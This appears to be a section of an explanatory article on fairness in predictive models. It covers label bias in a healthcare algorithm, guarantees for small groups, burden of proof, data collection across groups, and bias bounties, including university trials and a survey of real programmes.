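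The direct solution is to change the label. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the program's manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predictions of cost with predictions of how many active chronic conditions a patient would have. By one measure, this cut the bias by 86%. Once the label is a reasonable measure of illness, per-group optimality again means predicting the right thing. But noticing that the label is wrong requires separate data on what the program should have predicted.

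### Small groups

A finite sample can't support equally strong guarantees for groups of every size. Globus-Harris and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. One sets the tolerance at ε/P(g), where P(g) is the group's share of the population. With ε at 0.01, a group with 20% of the population gets a tolerance of 5 points and a group with 2% gets 50 points. The other uses the same tolerance for every group it covers but gives no guarantee for groups below a minimum size.

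Himmelreich and colleagues' objection to size weights in equal-error criteria also applies to the tolerance ε/P(g). Groups that already face injustice are often under-represented in data, so they get looser guarantees. The objection is weaker if the tolerance depends on the number of people from the group in the data instead of their share. A group with 1% of ten million records has 100,000 cases, which is plenty for a tight guarantee. The tolerance in the sleeping-experts method already depends on the number.

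A group may have a better rule than the lender's predictor but too few records to prove it. Suppose the new rule and the predictor disagree about 35% of the group, and the new rule is right in 25 of every 35 disagreements. The new rule is then 15 percentage points more accurate, and a standard one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 40 members of the group to distinguish that difference from chance. If the new rule is right in only 20 of every 35 disagreements, it is 5 percentage points more accurate and the test needs about 375 members.

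Himmelreich and colleagues show how much the burden of proof matters. Suppose a model must be right about at least 70% of every group, and we presume it is until the data show otherwise. With 1,000 people from a group, the model fails the test if its accuracy is below about 67%. With 20 people, it passes even if it is right about only 11 of them. Under Blum and Lykouris's standard, a predictor is similarly presumed fair until somebody produces a witness.

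Requiring the lender to prove its case, as Himmelreich and colleagues prefer in risky settings, works for a fixed level of accuracy, because the lender can measure it. It works less well for per-group optimality, because the lender would have to rule out every better rule for the group, including rules nobody has thought of. A small group therefore needs either more data or a minimum level of accuracy in addition to the per-group standard.

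### Reasons to collect better data

Per-group optimality gives the lender less reason to pay for that data than equal error rates do, because it compares the lender's predictor only with known rules. It can even discourage the lender from investing in data. Once the lender records a new feature, people can use it to write better rules and challenge the current predictor, which they can't do if the feature is never recorded.

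Outsiders may also be unable to make the lender collect better data. Suppose a researcher finds that a history of paying rent on time predicts repayment well in B. The lender has no rent records for its past applicants, so it can't check the claim on its own data. Globus-Harris and colleagues have no reliable way to validate improvements that depend on newly collected data, and they describe this as an open problem.

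They suggest, as a partial answer, that if many outsiders try to improve the predictions for a group and its error stays high, the problem is probably the data and not the training. This shows the lender where to invest but doesn't make it do so. A minimum rate of the kind Mittelstadt and colleagues propose would require the lender to improve results for that group.

A lender that collects more data has to divide its budget between groups. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study this choice for two groups when the same linear rule must apply to both, as American lenders usually assume the law requires. The lender first decides how much weight to give each group's error. If it already knows how the features are distributed in each group, the best number of records to collect from a group is proportional to the group's weight multiplied by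 a measure of how widely its features vary. For example, if the weights are equal and this measure is twice as large for group B as for group A, a lender collecting 1,000 records should take about 333 from A and 667 from B.

The advice changes if the designer must also estimate the distribution of the features. Mistakes in this estimate shift the compromise between the two groups' best rules, and the shift does more harm the more those rules differ. When they differ a lot, Fallah and colleagues recommend sampling the groups more evenly, even if one has a much larger weight. They also find that limited data can raise one group's error much more than the other's, even with the best available method, so the designer may not get the intended balance between the groups.

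### Bias bounties

Software companies often pay outsiders who find security flaws, a practice called a bug bounty. Globus-Harris and colleagues propose bias bounties on the same model, which let outsiders choose both the groups and the rules for comparison:

1. An outsider submits a group, in the form of a program that decides who belongs to it, and a rule that is supposed to predict better for that group.
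2. The company compares the rule with its current model on held-out cases that the outsiders can't see.
3. If using the rule for the group would lower the overall error by at least a set minimum, the company accepts it.
4. The company adds the group and rule to its model as an exception and pays the outsider.

Because a program must define the group, people can't collect the model's mistakes after the fact and call them a group. The rule shows that better predictions are possible, which excludes groups for which nobody can make good predictions, such as people in blurry photographs.

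The company can limit the total cost in advance by paying in proportion to the fall in overall error. If it pays $1,000 per percentage point and its model starts with an error of 28%, it can never pay more than $28,000. But people then earn more for the same improvement in a larger group. A rule that lowers a group's error by 12 points earns $2,400 if the group is 20% of the population and $120 if it is 1%. The minimum improvement also favors large groups. If the company requires the overall error to fall by half a point, a rule for a group that is 1% of the population has to cut that group's error by 50 points.

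Another problem is that when the company checks many submissions on the same held-out cases, people can learn from the results and fit their rules to those cases. Globus-Harris and colleagues show that if the company reveals only whether it accepted each submission, the number of cases it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. With a minimum improvement of 5 points and a 5% chance of failure, the worst-case bound in their theorem is about 5.5 million cases for 1,000 submissions and about 9.1 million for a million submissions.

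Globus-Harris and colleagues ran a first trial in 2022 with 83 students in 36 teams at the University of Pennsylvania, using census data. One of the most successful teams made 15 improvements and cut the error from 28.0% to 16.7%. Nearly all of the gain came from the first two, which gave men one new rule and women another. Because these two covered everybody, they mostly corrected a weak starting model. The other 13 lowered the error by only 0.3 points. The last one cut a group's error from 56% to 32%, but that group was less than 0.1% of the data. Teams that combined their own analysis with automated searches did better than teams that only used the searches. The trial left out the protections against overfitting, so the error rates may be higher on new people.

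*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) reports a second trial, run in spring 2023, in which 139 students in 45 teams improved a shared model of incomes in the southern United States, built from 485,906 census records. They submitted 6,914 pairs of a group and a rule, of which 3,137 came from one team whose automated submissions delayed everyone else's. Only 20 pairs, from 11 teams, were accepted into the shared model. Its final squared error on test data was about 0.01% lower than that of the best team's own model.

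The gain was tiny because the starting model was already good, and improvements became harder to find as the trial went on. One team always proposed a rule for the whole population and still had the fifth most accurate model. Most teams instead looked for groups they expected the model to serve badly. When they used sex to define a group, they chose women 96% of the time. Groups that students picked by hand were more likely to lead to accepted rules than groups found by automated methods. The students were taking a course on algorithmic fairness, and *Diversified Ensembling* doesn't test whether people from badly served groups would find problems the students missed.

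Bias bounties outside universities have worked differently. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, found five programmes, all run by American organisations between 2021 and 2024, most with prize pools between $7,000 and $24,000. Twitter was the only company that had held one for its own system, which cropped images. People submitted written reports and code, which judges scored. In a contest run by the US Department of Defense, the winner found that a chatbot discriminated against pregnant women and often assumed that senior officers were men. The paper describes no programme in which the organiser checked outsiders' rules on held-out data and added them to a model in use.

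Their survey also shows that the winners mostly had technical backgrounds, even in contests open to everyone. Twitter gave more points for harms that affected more users, and the Algorithmic Justice League, an American advocacy group, objected that this discouraged people from looking for harms to small groups such as transgender people. At a workshop on queer people's views of bias bounties, participants worried that taking part could reveal their identities. They also saw a conflict of interest when companies run bounties on their own systems, and thought there was little to make a company act on what it learns. They wanted the affected communities to own the bounties.
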